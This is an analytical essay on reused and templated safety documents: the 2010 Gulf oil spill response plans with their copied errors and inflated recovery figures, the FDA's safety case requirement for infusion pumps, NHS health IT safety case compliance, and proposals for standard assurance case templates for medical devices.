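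The evidence for individual companies supports the higher counts. At the hearing, Markey cited the walruses on page 11-6 of the ExxonMobil and Chevron plans and also named ConocoPhillips, and all three chief executives conceded the point. He also raised the Lutz entry with ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reports both errors in BP's plan, along with wrong phone numbers for several specialists at Texas A&M University and out-of-service numbers for two offices that rescue stranded marine mammals.

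Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, called the plan's mention of walruses an embarrassment and said it came from a broader study of marine mammals used in preparing regional plans. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips said the company relied more on Lutz's institution than on Lutz himself. Both answers are fair but limited. The mention of walruses did no harm, because responders would not have left oiled pelicans to look for them.

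The errors are more useful as evidence about the plans' readers. Anyone who knew the Gulf's wildlife and read page 11-6 carefully would have noticed the walruses, but apparently no one at the companies, the contractor or the regulator did. The regulator required each company to review its plan at least every two years, and the 2009 revisions of the BP and ExxonMobil plans came four years after Lutz's death, so there had been chances to catch the errors. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, from PEER, a group representing public employees in environmental agencies, concluded that no regulator had seriously read BP's plan. The walruses alone can't prove that, since an engineer might skip the list of animals and study the cleanup equipment closely. A company could also delete the walruses in a minute, or find them with software that compares texts, without being any better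 prepared for a spill.

### How much oil the companies could recover

The serious fault was in the worst-case spill figures, which looked reasonable. The table compares them with the two famous errors.

| Company | Walruses | Lutz's number | Spill the plan said the company could handle, in barrels a day, according to Waxman |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Yes | Yes | 250,000 |
| ExxonMobil | Yes | Yes | More than 150,000 |
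| Chevron | Yes | No | More than 200,000 |
| ConocoPhillips | Yes | Yes | No figure given |
| Shell | No | No | More than 200,000 |

The real spill was much smaller than BP's worst case. *Oil Spill Response Equipment Capabilities Analysis (Volume II)* (Buchholz, Krieger et al., 2016), a study for the US offshore safety regulator, puts the total at 4.2 million barrels, an average of about 48,000 a day. At the peak, more than 3,000 vessels worked on the spill, including over 800 skimmers to collect floating oil.

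Even so, the response recovered only 3% to 4% of the oil mechanically, or between 126,000 and 168,000 barrels. That three-month total is less than BP's plan said the company could handle in a day. "Handling" oil can also mean burning it or spraying it with dispersant, a chemical that breaks it into droplets, so a fairer comparison includes both. Burning removed about 5%, or 210,000 barrels, and dispersant sprayed from aircraft broke up an estimated 12 to 18 million gallons, or roughly 290,000 to 430,000 barrels. The total is about 620,000 to 810,000 barrels, around three days' worth at the rate in BP's plan. This leaves out oil that ships captured directly from the well and oil that dispersant broke up at the wellhead, but including them would not close the gap.

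The gap has a good deal to do with how federal regulations count equipment. They credit each skimmer with an "effective daily recovery capacity":

R = T × 24 × E

T is the number of barrels the skimmer can take in per hour, and E is an efficiency factor, normally 20%. A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counts as 4,800 barrels a day. The formula leaves out how quickly the skimmer can reach oil. To use invented numbers, if this skimmer sweeps a path 20 meters wide at half a meter per second through a slick a tenth of a millimeter thick, it meets about 23 barrels of oil an hour. That is about 540 a day if it never stops, roughly a ninth of its official capacity, and a larger pump would not increase it. Oil also changes as it weathers at sea, which Buchholz and colleagues identify as an inherent limit on skimming.

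A company could therefore complete this part of its plan accurately and still greatly overstate what it could recover. Tillerson told the hearing that the worst-case scenario was in the plan because the regulator and the Coast Guard required companies to calculate it using their methods. He added that the permit never guaranteed that oil would stay off the shore, and the regulations do require a response only "to the maximum extent practicable". But ExxonMobil had told the committee in writing that it was prepared to meet all its commitments, including those for the worst case. When Stupak pressed him on how the company would manage a spill four times the size of BP's, Tillerson said, "we are not well equipped to deal with them."

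The regulator had nevertheless approved all five plans, so its approval seems to have been worth little more than the acceptance of the Nimrod safety case.

Shell's plan offers a rough check on whether the shared text was to blame. Shell wrote more of its own plan, which didn't mention walruses or list a dead expert, but it gave a worst-case figure of the same order and relied on the same equipment contractor. Shell also gave the committee a separate plan for controlling a well. According to Waxman, that plan relied on the "top kill" (pumping heavy fluid into the well) and the "junk shot" (clogging the leak with debris), both of which had already failed at BP's well. One company is a small sample, but it suggests that copying explains the walruses and the empty sentence about experts better than it explains the recovery figures, which five companies writing their own plans with the official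 formula would also have got wrong.

### When plans should look alike

The companies' main defense was that their plans were alike because they relied on the same resources. All five would get equipment from the Marine Spill Response Corporation and counted on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi. Tillerson went further and said that "what we really should have is a unified plan", since everyone would have to respond with everything available no matter whose well had failed. The Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (2010) reported that one congressman, Parker Griffith, compared the plans to those of hospital emergency rooms, which probably also resemble one another.

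Much of this repetition is appropriate. All three plans quoted above include a table for estimating the volume of a slick from its color. BP and ExxonMobil allow 25 gallons per square mile for oil that is barely visible, and Shell allows 0.000008 gallons per square yard, the same amount in different units. The relationship between a slick's color and its thickness doesn't depend on who spilled the oil, so nobody would be safer if each company used a different number. The same goes for the Coast Guard's telephone numbers and the contractor's list of boats.

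Similarity is suspicious on questions whose answers depend on the company or the well, such as how fast a well could flow, how long a relief well would take to drill and who has the authority to spend money. Identical answers suggest that somebody filled them in without considering the particular company or well. BP used one model for all its wells in the Gulf, based on a location about 33 miles from the accident, according to the Press Herald. Griffith's comparison is also weaker here, because hospitals use their emergency procedures every day and find out when a telephone number is wrong.

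Even an accurate shared entry can mislead if readers add the plans together. Five companies that list the same dispersant still have only 22,000 gallons at Kiln between them, and responders used about 1.7 million gallons on the BP spill. Reading any single plan, however carefully, would not have revealed this problem. Two weeks after the hearing, the three chairmen asked the other four companies in a letter what equipment they could call on while their common contractor was busy with BP (Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans*, 2010).

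### Fantasy documents

More than a decade before the spill, the sociologist Lee Clarke described plans like these as "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He meant plans for controlling disasters that an organization has little experience of and no good reason to think it can control. His examples include plans for responding to a large oil spill in Alaska, written before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and for surviving a nuclear war. Clarke argues that such plans are mainly symbolic, reassuring the public and regulators that experts have the danger under control. Planners often produce them by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of something they already manage.

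The recovery figures fit this description well. Companies had experience of small spills, and the formula reduced planning for a blowout to having enough pumps. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, who was not hostile to the industry, said the real contingency plan had been to "cross your fingers and hope a blowout preventer works". He said everyone had come to trust the preventer, a set of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

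Clarke's idea also distinguishes copied text from unrealistic promises, two faults that speakers at the hearing tended to treat as one. A fantasy document need not contain any copied text, and its writers may be sincere and careful. A team could have spent a year on an original plan for the Gulf, checked every telephone number, and still promised to collect 250,000 barrels a day. That promise would make the plan a fantasy document. Copying makes such a plan easy to produce and leaves embarrassing traces.

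The label doesn't apply to every part of the Gulf plans. BP America's chairman, Lamar McKay, told the hearing that the response plans had been the foundation of the response and that the command structure had worked. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but an organization can prepare contact lists and a chain of command in advance and practice using them.

### What the regulator changed

Three days after the hearing, the regulator addressed the missing detail about blowouts. It told companies to describe a blowout scenario in their drilling proposals, including the likely flow rate, the time needed to drill a relief well, and the assumptions behind the worst-case figure. An estimate for a particular well is harder to copy from another plan than a sentence about technical experts. In November 2010 the regulator also told companies drilling from floating rigs to show that they had access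 to equipment for capping and containing a well on the seabed. This filled a real gap, since a capping device had stopped the BP leak. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell set up a joint company to supply containment equipment, so they now have a good reason to name the same equipment in their plans.

The Interior Department also broke up the Minerals Management Service, and since 2011 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement has reviewed the response plans. The recovery formula was still in the regulations in 2016, nearly two decades after the old agency issued them. That year, Buchholz and colleagues reported that the bureau was considering a replacement called Estimated Recovery System Potential, which accounts for how much oil a skimmer can reach. They recommended that the bureau consider fixed arrival times and minimum amounts of equipment, based partly on the Coast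 Guard's rules for spills from ships.

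## Infusion pumps: safety cases sent to the US regulator

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids, such as liquid food, into a patient at a controlled rate. A pump that runs too fast, or stops without sounding an alarm, can do serious harm. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, 2016). Common problems included software errors, silent alarms, failed batteries, broken parts, and controls or instructions that led users to make mistakes. Manufacturers sometimes gave the cause as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these failures to the design.

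In April 2010 FDA wrote to manufacturers about the problems and published draft guidance asking them to submit a safety case with any application to sell a new or modified pump. FDA had no experience with safety cases, so it limited the request to this one type of high-risk device. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes other steps taken at about the same time. The agency offered to have its own experts examine pump software before a company applied, and from November 2011 it inspected all 20 registered manufacturers.

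Manufacturers usually bring a pump to the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which they show that it is as safe and effective as a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. This is itself a kind of reuse, and a new pump can inherit the old one's weaknesses as well as its reputation. The 56,000 reports were about pumps already in use, so being as safe as those pumps was a low standard. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement justifying the paperwork, still described the aim as showing that a pump is "comparably safe". But a safety case also had to explain how the manufacturer had dealt with the new pump's own hazards.

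### Fifty-six hazards at an hour each

In the draft guidance, FDA listed 56 potential hazards and recommended that manufacturers address every one that applied to their pump. US agencies must estimate how much work their paperwork creates, and FDA estimated that a safety case would take 56 hours, or about one hour per hazard. It recognized that manufacturers might find hazards missing from the list, but assumed that these would offset the listed hazards that didn't apply.

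FDA described the response in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014). One commenter said an hour was far too little because a company must re-evaluate each hazard at several stages of development, and FDA doubled its estimate. When FDA asked for comments again in 2013, it received two much higher estimates. One was for a team already experienced with safety cases. The other came from a commenter who had created a template for pump safety cases and informally surveyed manufacturers, whose answers averaged 12.83 person-months and went as high as 36.

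| Estimate | Hours per safety case | Hours per listed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2010 | 56 | 1 |
| FDA, revised | 112 | 2 |
| Commenter, for an experienced team | 560 | 10 |
| Commenter's survey, assuming 160 hours a month | About 2,050 | About 37 |

FDA kept its figure of 112 hours, or $7,280, per submission. It set the survey aside because the commenter had not explained the method or said how many hours made up a month. It rejected the 560-hour figure because it included work that other rules already required, such as gathering data from across product development. FDA also didn't count the work of identifying hazards completely and finding effective ways to control them, since manufacturers had to do that anyway. It said this work had taken much of the effort during the two years it spent helping to draft argument structures for pumps.

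The manufacturers had an interest in a high estimate and FDA in a low one, but most of the gap comes from different ideas of what making a safety case involves. FDA's estimate covers writing up an analysis the manufacturer has already done. An hour or two per hazard might be enough for that, but the writing would be unlikely to uncover a new danger. FDA itself advised developing the safety case alongside the pump, while the design could still change, which is closer to the work the manufacturers were counting. Multiplying a fixed list by a fixed time also treats the safety case as a form with 56 entries to fill in.

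### What was wrong with the first submissions

In August 2010, four months after the draft guidance, the chief of the FDA branch that reviews pumps said manufacturers' early attempts at safety cases had not been particularly successful. The Gray Sheet, a trade publication for the device industry, reported his comments in *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*. By April 2011, Richard Chapman, then head of the branch, was saying that the need to prepare safety cases was slowing down submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

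The advice that FDA gave in its final guidance, in December 2014, suggests what the reviewers had found lacking. It based several recommendations on its "experience reviewing safety cases":

- a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete
- reasons for the criteria the manufacturer uses to judge whether a safety control is acceptable
- a trace from every hazardous situation to at least one control, with tests of that control in the finished design
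- a summary to guide reviewers, if the manufacturer uses a format of its own

The early safety cases probably listed hazards without showing that anyone had searched thoroughly for others, and set pass marks without justifying them. This is an inference from the remedies, and some of the advice may reflect later submissions. A manufacturer could make either mistake with or without a template. But the official list may have encouraged the first, because a company could simply cite it when asked how it knew it had found all the hazards.

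The regulator was learning too. In a 2011 presentation to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the speaker listed what a regulator would have to tell manufacturers, including how much evidence is enough and who owns evidence that contains trade secrets. The speaker added that a regulator would need to be fair to companies that did not use safety cases, and that forcing them to do so might cause a backlash.

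### The pilot and what it measured

The FDA ran a pilot covering 30 pump submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012. It found that safety cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn submissions. Manufacturers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, while the agency's own review time did not change significantly. The FDA's summary gives the direction of each change but no figures, and it does not describe the submissions used for comparison.

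These results are evidence against the fear that safety cases would overload the review system. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because each has a good and a bad explanation. Manufacturers may have taken longer to reply because reviewers asked better questions, or because the format was unfamiliar. A withdrawn submission may have been wasted work, or its withdrawal may have kept a dangerous pump from reaching patients.

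The rise in clearances is the hardest to interpret. In the invented example below, manufacturers submit 100 pumps, of which 80 are safe. Safety cases could raise the number of clearances from 54 to 76 in two ways.

| | Without safety cases | Safety cases make every pump look better | Safety cases help reviewers tell pumps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pumps cleared, out of 80 | 48 | 64 | 72 |
| Unsafe pumps cleared, out of 20 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
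| Total cleared | 54 | 76 | 76 |
| Likelihood ratio of a clearance | 2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

The number of unsafe pumps on the market doubles in the middle column and falls by a third in the last, yet FDA's measures could look the same in both. Safety cases could also have led manufacturers to design safer pumps, in which case clearances would rise because the pumps were better. There were only 30 submissions, and FDA was also holding early meetings with manufacturers and inspecting their factories at the time, so it would be hard to attribute any particular change to the safety cases.

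Recalls and adverse events would be a more direct test. FDA had published no update on pump incident rates by the time Sujan and colleagues looked. Five years later, Sujan and Habli (2021) reported in *Safety cases for digital health innovations* that nobody had evaluated the effect on adverse events. However, anyone can use FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) database to look up adverse events and recalls for a type of device from 2011 onwards.

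A useful study would compare pumps cleared with and without a safety case, allowing for their age and how many are in use. Counting the reports from each year would not be enough, because the total depends on how many pumps are in use and how readily hospitals report problems, and hospitals keep using pumps that FDA cleared before it asked for safety cases. The study would also have to count the harm from delays in getting new pumps to market. Industry speakers at an FDA workshop said stricter requirements might reduce recalls but keep safer designs off the market for longer, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps*. Sujan and Habli think healthcare is better placed for such research than most industries with safety cases, because adverse events are frequent enough for statistics.

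### A safety case for each new device

In the final guidance, FDA wrote that "any newly developed device should have its own unique safety case", because the hazards and requirements depend on the device. It also asked for a safety case for any modified pump that did not already have one. The guidance is not binding, and "should" means a recommendation. FDA did not prescribe a format, but it encouraged manufacturers to reuse high-level structures or patterns from earlier pump safety cases, provided they made sure that these applied to the new system.

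The two pieces of advice are compatible and close to what Kelly and McDermid intended for patterns. A manufacturer can reuse the reasoning that every hazard needs a control and every control needs a test, but it has to find the hazards of its own pump. FDA stopped well short of the product-specific templates that Wassyng and colleagues favor.

FDA named four broad hazards that every safety case should address: errors in delivering the drug, the wrong therapy, contamination and physical injury. It listed more specific hazards as examples, in tables grouped by source. These include a pump placed so high above the patient that the drug flows in by gravity, a stuck key that enters the wrong dose, and warnings that appear so often that users ignore them. FDA called the tables "an example framework" for the manufacturer's own analysis, and told companies to also search complaints, recalls and the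 published literature on similar pumps.

A hurried manufacturer could still go through the tables and write a sentence for each line. The separate argument for completeness makes that less likely to succeed, because it gives a reviewer grounds to reject a safety case that covers only FDA's examples. The traceability check is weaker protection because it catches a hazard with no control, but not one with the wrong control. The entry for H73 on the Nimrod would have passed this check once someone had written "Tolerable" next to it and cited a test.

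FDA also told manufacturers that its reviewers use data from pumps already on sale to check the arguments in a safety case. This is a stronger safeguard than any rule about format. If a company claims that its alarm almost never fails, but hospitals have been complaining about the same alarm on its previous model, reviewers have reason to doubt the claim, however well written the safety case is. The method works less well for a new design because reviewers have no record to check the claims against.

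Reviewers need time for such checks, but the FDA planned no extra staff for the safety cases. The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014) reported that the agency also appeared to have softened its expectation that manufacturers always carry out clinical studies.

Outsiders cannot tell how well manufacturers have followed the guidance. FDA keeps a safety case as confidential as the rest of a 510(k) submission, and said in its 2014 statement that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results. The shared text in the oil companies' response plans came to light because a congressional committee obtained all five plans at once. Only FDA's reviewers can compare infusion pump safety cases in that way.

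### Twenty safety cases from the English health service

The best published evidence on real medical safety cases comes from England and concerns software. The National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for health IT, such as electronic prescribing and patient records. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case for the product, and DCB0160 requires each organization that uses it, such as a hospital, to produce one for its own setting. A manufacturer can therefore use the same safety case for every customer, but each customer's own safety case should be different.

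That division of labor makes sense for pumps too. A "smart" pump checks doses against a digital drug library, which hospital staff may have compiled. The manufacturer cannot know whether doctors will confuse the drug concentrations in that library. Sujan and Habli discuss a 2020 investigation by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which found that hospitals adopting smart pumps did not fully understand who would use them or how they would work with other IT systems.

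In *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (2018), Habli, White and colleagues studied how organizations applied the two standards. They held three workshops with 34 clinicians, engineers and safety assessors, and five safety experts then reviewed the safety case reports for 20 systems. The strengths they found were that organizations followed a systematic process and involved clinicians closely, often in the lead.

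The content was weaker. Most of the reports lacked a detailed description of the system and the clinical setting. Some hazards were described in such technical terms that there was no mention of harm to a patient ("network unavailability"), and others were so general that they could have applied anywhere ("wrong prescription"). Hospitals commonly started from the manufacturer's list of hazards, sometimes without adapting it to local conditions. One workshop participant said hazards were "often lifted from other documents".

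The study also found confirmation bias, though it does not use the term. Money and staff for safety work were scarce, and organizations that had them typically used them "to confirm, rather than assess" that the risk was acceptable. Under the standards, an analyst should estimate the severity and likelihood of a harm and combine them into a risk rating. One participant described people who started with the rating and then looked at severity and likelihood "as validation".

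Habli and colleagues drew the reasoning behind the standards as a single GSN diagram, which moves from the hazards to the risks that remain after controls. They concluded that the problem lay in how people carried out the work, not in the structure of the argument. The participant who complained of copied hazards also said the job tended to fall to one clinician at the last minute, as a tick-box exercise. People in that position will copy whatever is available. Some participants wanted more sharing, and asked for anonymized hazard lists for common systems, with practical guidance on using them.

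The study is limited evidence about copying. NHS Digital, which received the safety cases, chose the 20 reports and had its own staff review them, one reader per report. The published results give only themes, so readers cannot tell how many of the 20 contained borrowed hazards.

Sujan and colleagues had warned of this danger two years earlier, when they compared safety case practice in six British industries and asked whether healthcare should follow. They worried that hospitals, which mostly react to harm after it happens, would treat the safety case as one more document for the regulator. They suggested using it to set out the risks in a service, without having to prove that these were acceptably low. Like Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case", this changes what the author is trying to establish. A hospital would be rewarded for finding a problem but, as Sujan and colleagues point out, only if regulators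 promised not to punish it for what it disclosed.

### How many NHS systems have a safety case at all

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in England in early 2025 for their study *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. They received data from 178, covering 14,747 deployments of digital technology (a product used at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments). Among deployments for which organizations could give an answer, 17.3% had both required safety cases, about 13% had one, and 70.1% had neither. These figures add up to slightly more than 100% because some organizations answered only some of the questions.

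In the median hospital trust, about a quarter of the technologies had both safety cases. Thirteen organizations reported full compliance and 16 reported none. Central London Community Healthcare reported that 32 of its 48 systems had both in its response to a freedom of information request, *FOI/25/360* (2025).

Both standards are legal requirements, but no central body monitors compliance. Sujan and Habli reported in 2021 that the NHS enforced them only for systems connected directly to its national infrastructure. Some trusts told the researchers that they reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when upgrading them. Three of the four authors have commercial or professional ties to digital health companies, and two of them sell clinical safety services, so they stand to gain from stricter enforcement. But the numbers came from the NHS organizations themselves, which had no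 reason to make themselves look worse.

The audit counted safety cases without reading them. Oskrochi and colleagues acknowledge that some were "boiler plate", meaning minimally adapted templates, and that some organizations had adopted another organization's safety case whole. They don't estimate how many. The share of deployments with two sound safety cases is therefore probably below 17.3%, though a few organizations may have done work they didn't record.

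These figures mean that for seven in ten NHS deployments, the realistic alternative to a copied safety case is no safety case. A copied one might alert a hospital to a hazard it had overlooked. But it might also remove the hospital's reason to keep looking for hazards, as the false entries in the Nimrod's safety case did.

Staffing helps to explain why people copy. Clinical safety officers, the clinicians who oversee this work, typically qualify after nine to 12 hours of training. A follow-up study by the same researchers, reported by BMJ Group in August 2026, found that trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time officers, many of whom fitted the role around other duties. Trusts had an average of 107 technologies, or about 82 per full-time officer, which leaves fewer than three working days a year for each technology. FDA's estimate for a single pump was equivalent to 14 days, which the manufacturers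 thought far too low.

In the 2025 follow-up, the researchers call for a national regulator to enforce the standards, and for central assessment of products combined with local management of risk. They also propose a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, preferably public, and a way for trusts to share their local ones. Very few safety cases are public now. Habli and colleagues called the lack of public examples a major deficit, and Oskrochi and colleagues withheld their full dataset because it could damage the reputations of the organizations in it. A shared database would make copying easier, but it would also let anyone compare two hospitals' safety cases and see whether one was largely copied from the other.

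## The proposal to make templates the standard for medical devices

People who write safety cases copy from old ones whether or not anyone approves. Supporters of reuse accept this and want the copying done carefully. In *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid (1997) proposed using patterns to do this.

They also argue that cut-and-paste carries over unnoticed assumptions and errors, and that a company cannot plan around such informal copying because nobody knows in advance which old arguments will be useful. Different teams may argue the same point in slightly different ways for no reason, and the company keeps no record of its best arguments. Smith and Harrison looked at the same habit in hazard analysis, the search for dangers on which a safety case relies. Exhaustive methods take so long that analysts typically copy and paste, at the risk of making the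 analysis less rigorous.

### What a good pattern asks for

A pattern comes with notes on its purpose, where it applies, what the user still has to prove and what can go wrong. Kelly and McDermid published one in full for the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The user must show that no intolerable risk remains, that every tolerable risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and that all other risks are negligible. For each tolerable hazard, the user must also show that the system could not provide some benefit without the hazard, that the company has taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive.

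On the Nimrod, the team closed the entry for hazard H73 by rating it "Tolerable". Under this pattern, they would also have had to name a measure against the fire for a risk with that rating, though they might have named the suppression system that did not exist. The pattern is weaker on intolerable risks, because a reference to the hazard log is enough if the log has never contained any. That is close to the shortcut Kelly criticized in 2008 as an "approximation to the truth".

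*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) reports two real-world case studies of a later set of patterns. One criterion was whether the patterns revealed gaps in the assurance, which is a good test for any reusable argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now publishes a catalogue of patterns and warns that some need updating to match the current GSN standard.

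### From patterns to a whole template

Kelly and McDermid wanted to offer guidance that engineers could adapt, rather than strict rules. A group at McMaster University in Canada thought software engineers already had too few rules. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010) compared software engineers with civil engineers. The Canadian standard for concrete buildings tells a designer how to calculate the bending force on a footing, and requires the concrete in a thin shell to reach a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. An inspector can check both the calculation and the strength. With safety cases, each company chooses its own argument, and the group doubted that regulators could cope with hundreds of one-off cases. At the time, they thought templates "may help – but probably not enough".

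By 2015 Wassyng and colleagues were more hopeful. They proposed that manufacturers, researchers and regulators should together write a nearly complete assurance case for each type of device, before any company develops a particular product, and use it in place of existing standards. Those standards mostly prescribe how to develop software, and a company can follow every step and still build a bad pump. They also seldom state how good a piece of evidence has to be.

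The template would therefore give each piece of evidence an acceptance criterion, a condition set in advance that the evidence must meet to support a claim. It would also explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. According to *A Template for an Assurance Case* (Wassyng, 2015), most assurance cases omit this explanation. A typical diagram has a box labeled "Argue over mitigation of hazards" but no argument. This is like writing "Argue over the product of known primes + 1" as a proof that there are infinitely many primes, which identifies the method without giving the reasoning.

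Because products differ, the template has optional branches. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, a follow-up chapter by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, gives examples from insulin pumps. Some pumps have a light for reading the screen in the dark, and manufacturers of pumps without one skip the branch about the light's effect on the battery. Every pump needs a connector for its tubing, so every manufacturer completes exactly one of several connector branches. A pump may receive glucose readings from a meter, have the user type them in, or allow both, and its manufacturer completes a branch for each method the pump supports.

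### One branch, from the top claim to the evidence

The top claim for a medical device such as a pump is that it adequately does what its designers intended, with a tolerable risk of harm, in the environment it is meant for. Four claims support it, and they differ slightly between the 2015 article and the chapter.

| Subject | 2015 article | Follow-up chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They are correct and include what safety, security and the operators need | Same |
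| Implementation | The device adequately meets its requirements, and building it has added no unmitigated hazards | Same |
| Change | The device is robust to changes its designers can reasonably expect, and changes over its lifetime will not make it less safe | Changes over its lifetime will not make it less safe |
| Fourth claim | The device stays safe when its hardware malfunctions | People will operate the device within its designers' assumptions |

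Specific hazards come lower down, under requirements and implementation. Wassyng and colleagues placed them there because they think a safety argument must also show that the device does its job. They had heard of operators removing a protective cone from radiation machines because it prevented them from treating obese patients. If a device doesn't do what its users need, they find ways around its protections that whoever wrote the hazard list may not have foreseen.

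The example of evidence concerns buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Such errors in FDA-approved pumps have led to patients' deaths, Wassyng and colleagues report, although commercial tools could easily have found them. The tools use static analysis, which means searching the code for errors without running it. This branch would fit under the implementation claim:

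- **Claim:** the software is free from common runtime errors.
- **Argument:** static analysis found no anomalies that remain unresolved.
- **Evidence:** the results of the static analysis.

This blank is useful because a pump with a buffer overflow will probably fail the analysis and a pump without one can pass, so a pass is some evidence that the pump has no overflow. The manufacturer can still add other protections, such as a programming language that rules out many of these errors. The word "unresolved" is the weak point, because an engineer who is behind schedule can resolve a warning by declaring it a false alarm. The template would therefore have to state who may dismiss a warning and on what grounds. A clean result is also no evidence that the pump delivers the right dose.

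### What a shared template would improve

Few engineers are skilled at constructing arguments, but a community can make sure that some who are skilled help write the template. Small companies would then benefit from expertise they could not otherwise afford. Because real assurance cases are mostly trade secrets, the template would also be a rare public example of a good one. Regulators could contribute what they have learned from adverse event reports. If somebody found a flaw, the community would correct it once and every manufacturer would use the corrected version.

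Wassyng and colleagues also believe that writing the template before building the product "should definitely help in avoiding confirmation bias". They offer no measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. Suppose a manufacturer builds a pump and finds that its low-battery alarm sounds eight minutes before the battery dies. Without a criterion set in advance, the manufacturer may come to see eight minutes as enough, but if the template requires ten, it has to fix the alarm or defend the shortfall in writing.

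Someone still has to choose the ten minutes, and a criterion fixed early is harder to change even when it is wrong. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) uses a similar alarm to show how a requirement can obscure the danger it is meant to prevent. The alarm must sound between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. A manufacturer can prove that it does, with old batteries as well as new ones, without learning whether a nurse will hear it and reach the pump in time, which depends on the ward.

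Manufacturers could still bend a template standard in their favor. They would help to set the criteria, and they know what their current pumps can pass. A company could also depart from the template as long as it documented the change. But a documented departure gives a reviewer something specific to question, which is an improvement on an unwritten standard.

### Mindless compliance

Wassyng and colleagues concede that a template "always opens the door for 'mindless compliance'", but they expect the acceptance criteria and stated assumptions to limit such compliance. In the chapter, they add that the wording should make developers consider each claim seriously, and that developers should explain in writing why their evidence is sufficient.

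Careful wording of the criteria can encourage scrutiny only to a limited extent. More exact criteria take less thought to meet, but criteria that require more judgment are easier to satisfy with boilerplate. A rule about unresolved anomalies is fairly exact, whereas the claim that the requirements are correct, on which the rest of the case depends, requires much more judgment.

Reviewers may also stop thinking about the argument. Weinstock and Goodenough, of the Software Engineering Institute, a research center funded by the US Department of Defense, hoped that reusable arguments would speed up FDA's reviews. A reviewer who recognized a pattern from an earlier successful submission would check that its assumptions still held, that the manufacturer had filled it in properly and that the evidence was appropriate, "without delving into the intricacies of the actual argument". They noted that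 the resulting list of evidence looks much like a checklist, except that each item has a specific purpose in the argument. This is efficient if the argument is sound, but if it is flawed, the manufacturer may trust the template because experts wrote it, and the reviewer may trust it because a colleague accepted it last time.

The same researchers drafted a template that uses the results of user tests to support the claim that a pump's controls are safe, but also requires the manufacturer to rule out several ways the tests could mislead. The test users may be more capable or motivated than real users, more recently trained than a nurse on a ward, or biased because the manufacturer is paying for the study. The staff collecting the data may also have helped them. An author can still answer carelessly, but cannot complete the template by looking only for supporting evidence.

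### One omission in every pump

Wassyng and colleagues accept that every template will have omissions and that engineers still need a way to recognize them. They also expect most developers to use the template with little modification. They count this as a benefit because it would help regulators build expertise, but it would also copy any omission into nearly every product.

Suppose 50 pump manufacturers independently write their own safety cases, and each has a 10% chance of missing a certain hazard. On average, five safety cases will miss it, and the chance that at least one will is 99.5%. Now suppose experts write a single template with a 2% chance of missing the hazard, and all 50 manufacturers follow it. The average falls to one, but there is a 98% chance that none of the safety cases miss the hazard and a 2% chance that all 50 do.

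A template improves safety cases on average, but it makes the worst outcome worse because a hazard it omits can be missing from every safety case. The omission is also harder to notice. If 45 safety cases discuss a hazard, a reviewer has a good chance of seeing that the other five don't. If none of them discusses it, the first sign of trouble may be an injured patient. The community can then correct the template for future pumps, but pumps already in hospitals stay as they are until somebody recalls or updates them.

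This comparison is too favorable to the manufacturers, because it depends on their making mistakes independently. The oil companies' spill plans suggest that they don't. Companies that already copy from each other share omissions too, but without the benefit of the experts.

The infusion pump case by Weinstock and Goodenough shows how easily gaps arise. They planned a complete case for an imaginary "generic infusion pump", but with limited resources they developed only the part about how caregivers program it. They left the branch on malfunctions undeveloped and set aside other hazards, such as a top-heavy stand that could fall on the patient. These omissions are reasonable in an illustration that discloses them, but they would be dangerous in a standard. The finished part also has a weakness. To show that programming errors are rare, it relies on a log of the errors that staff discover,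 which would also have few entries if staff missed most errors.

Experts also disagree about how to organize such a case. Weinstock and Goodenough prefer to start from hazards, because a list of requirements can hide the reasons for them. Wassyng and colleagues prefer to start from requirements, and think that documenting how each known hazard was handled encourages confirmation bias. A committee setting a standard template would have to choose one approach, and every pump's safety case would then have to follow it.

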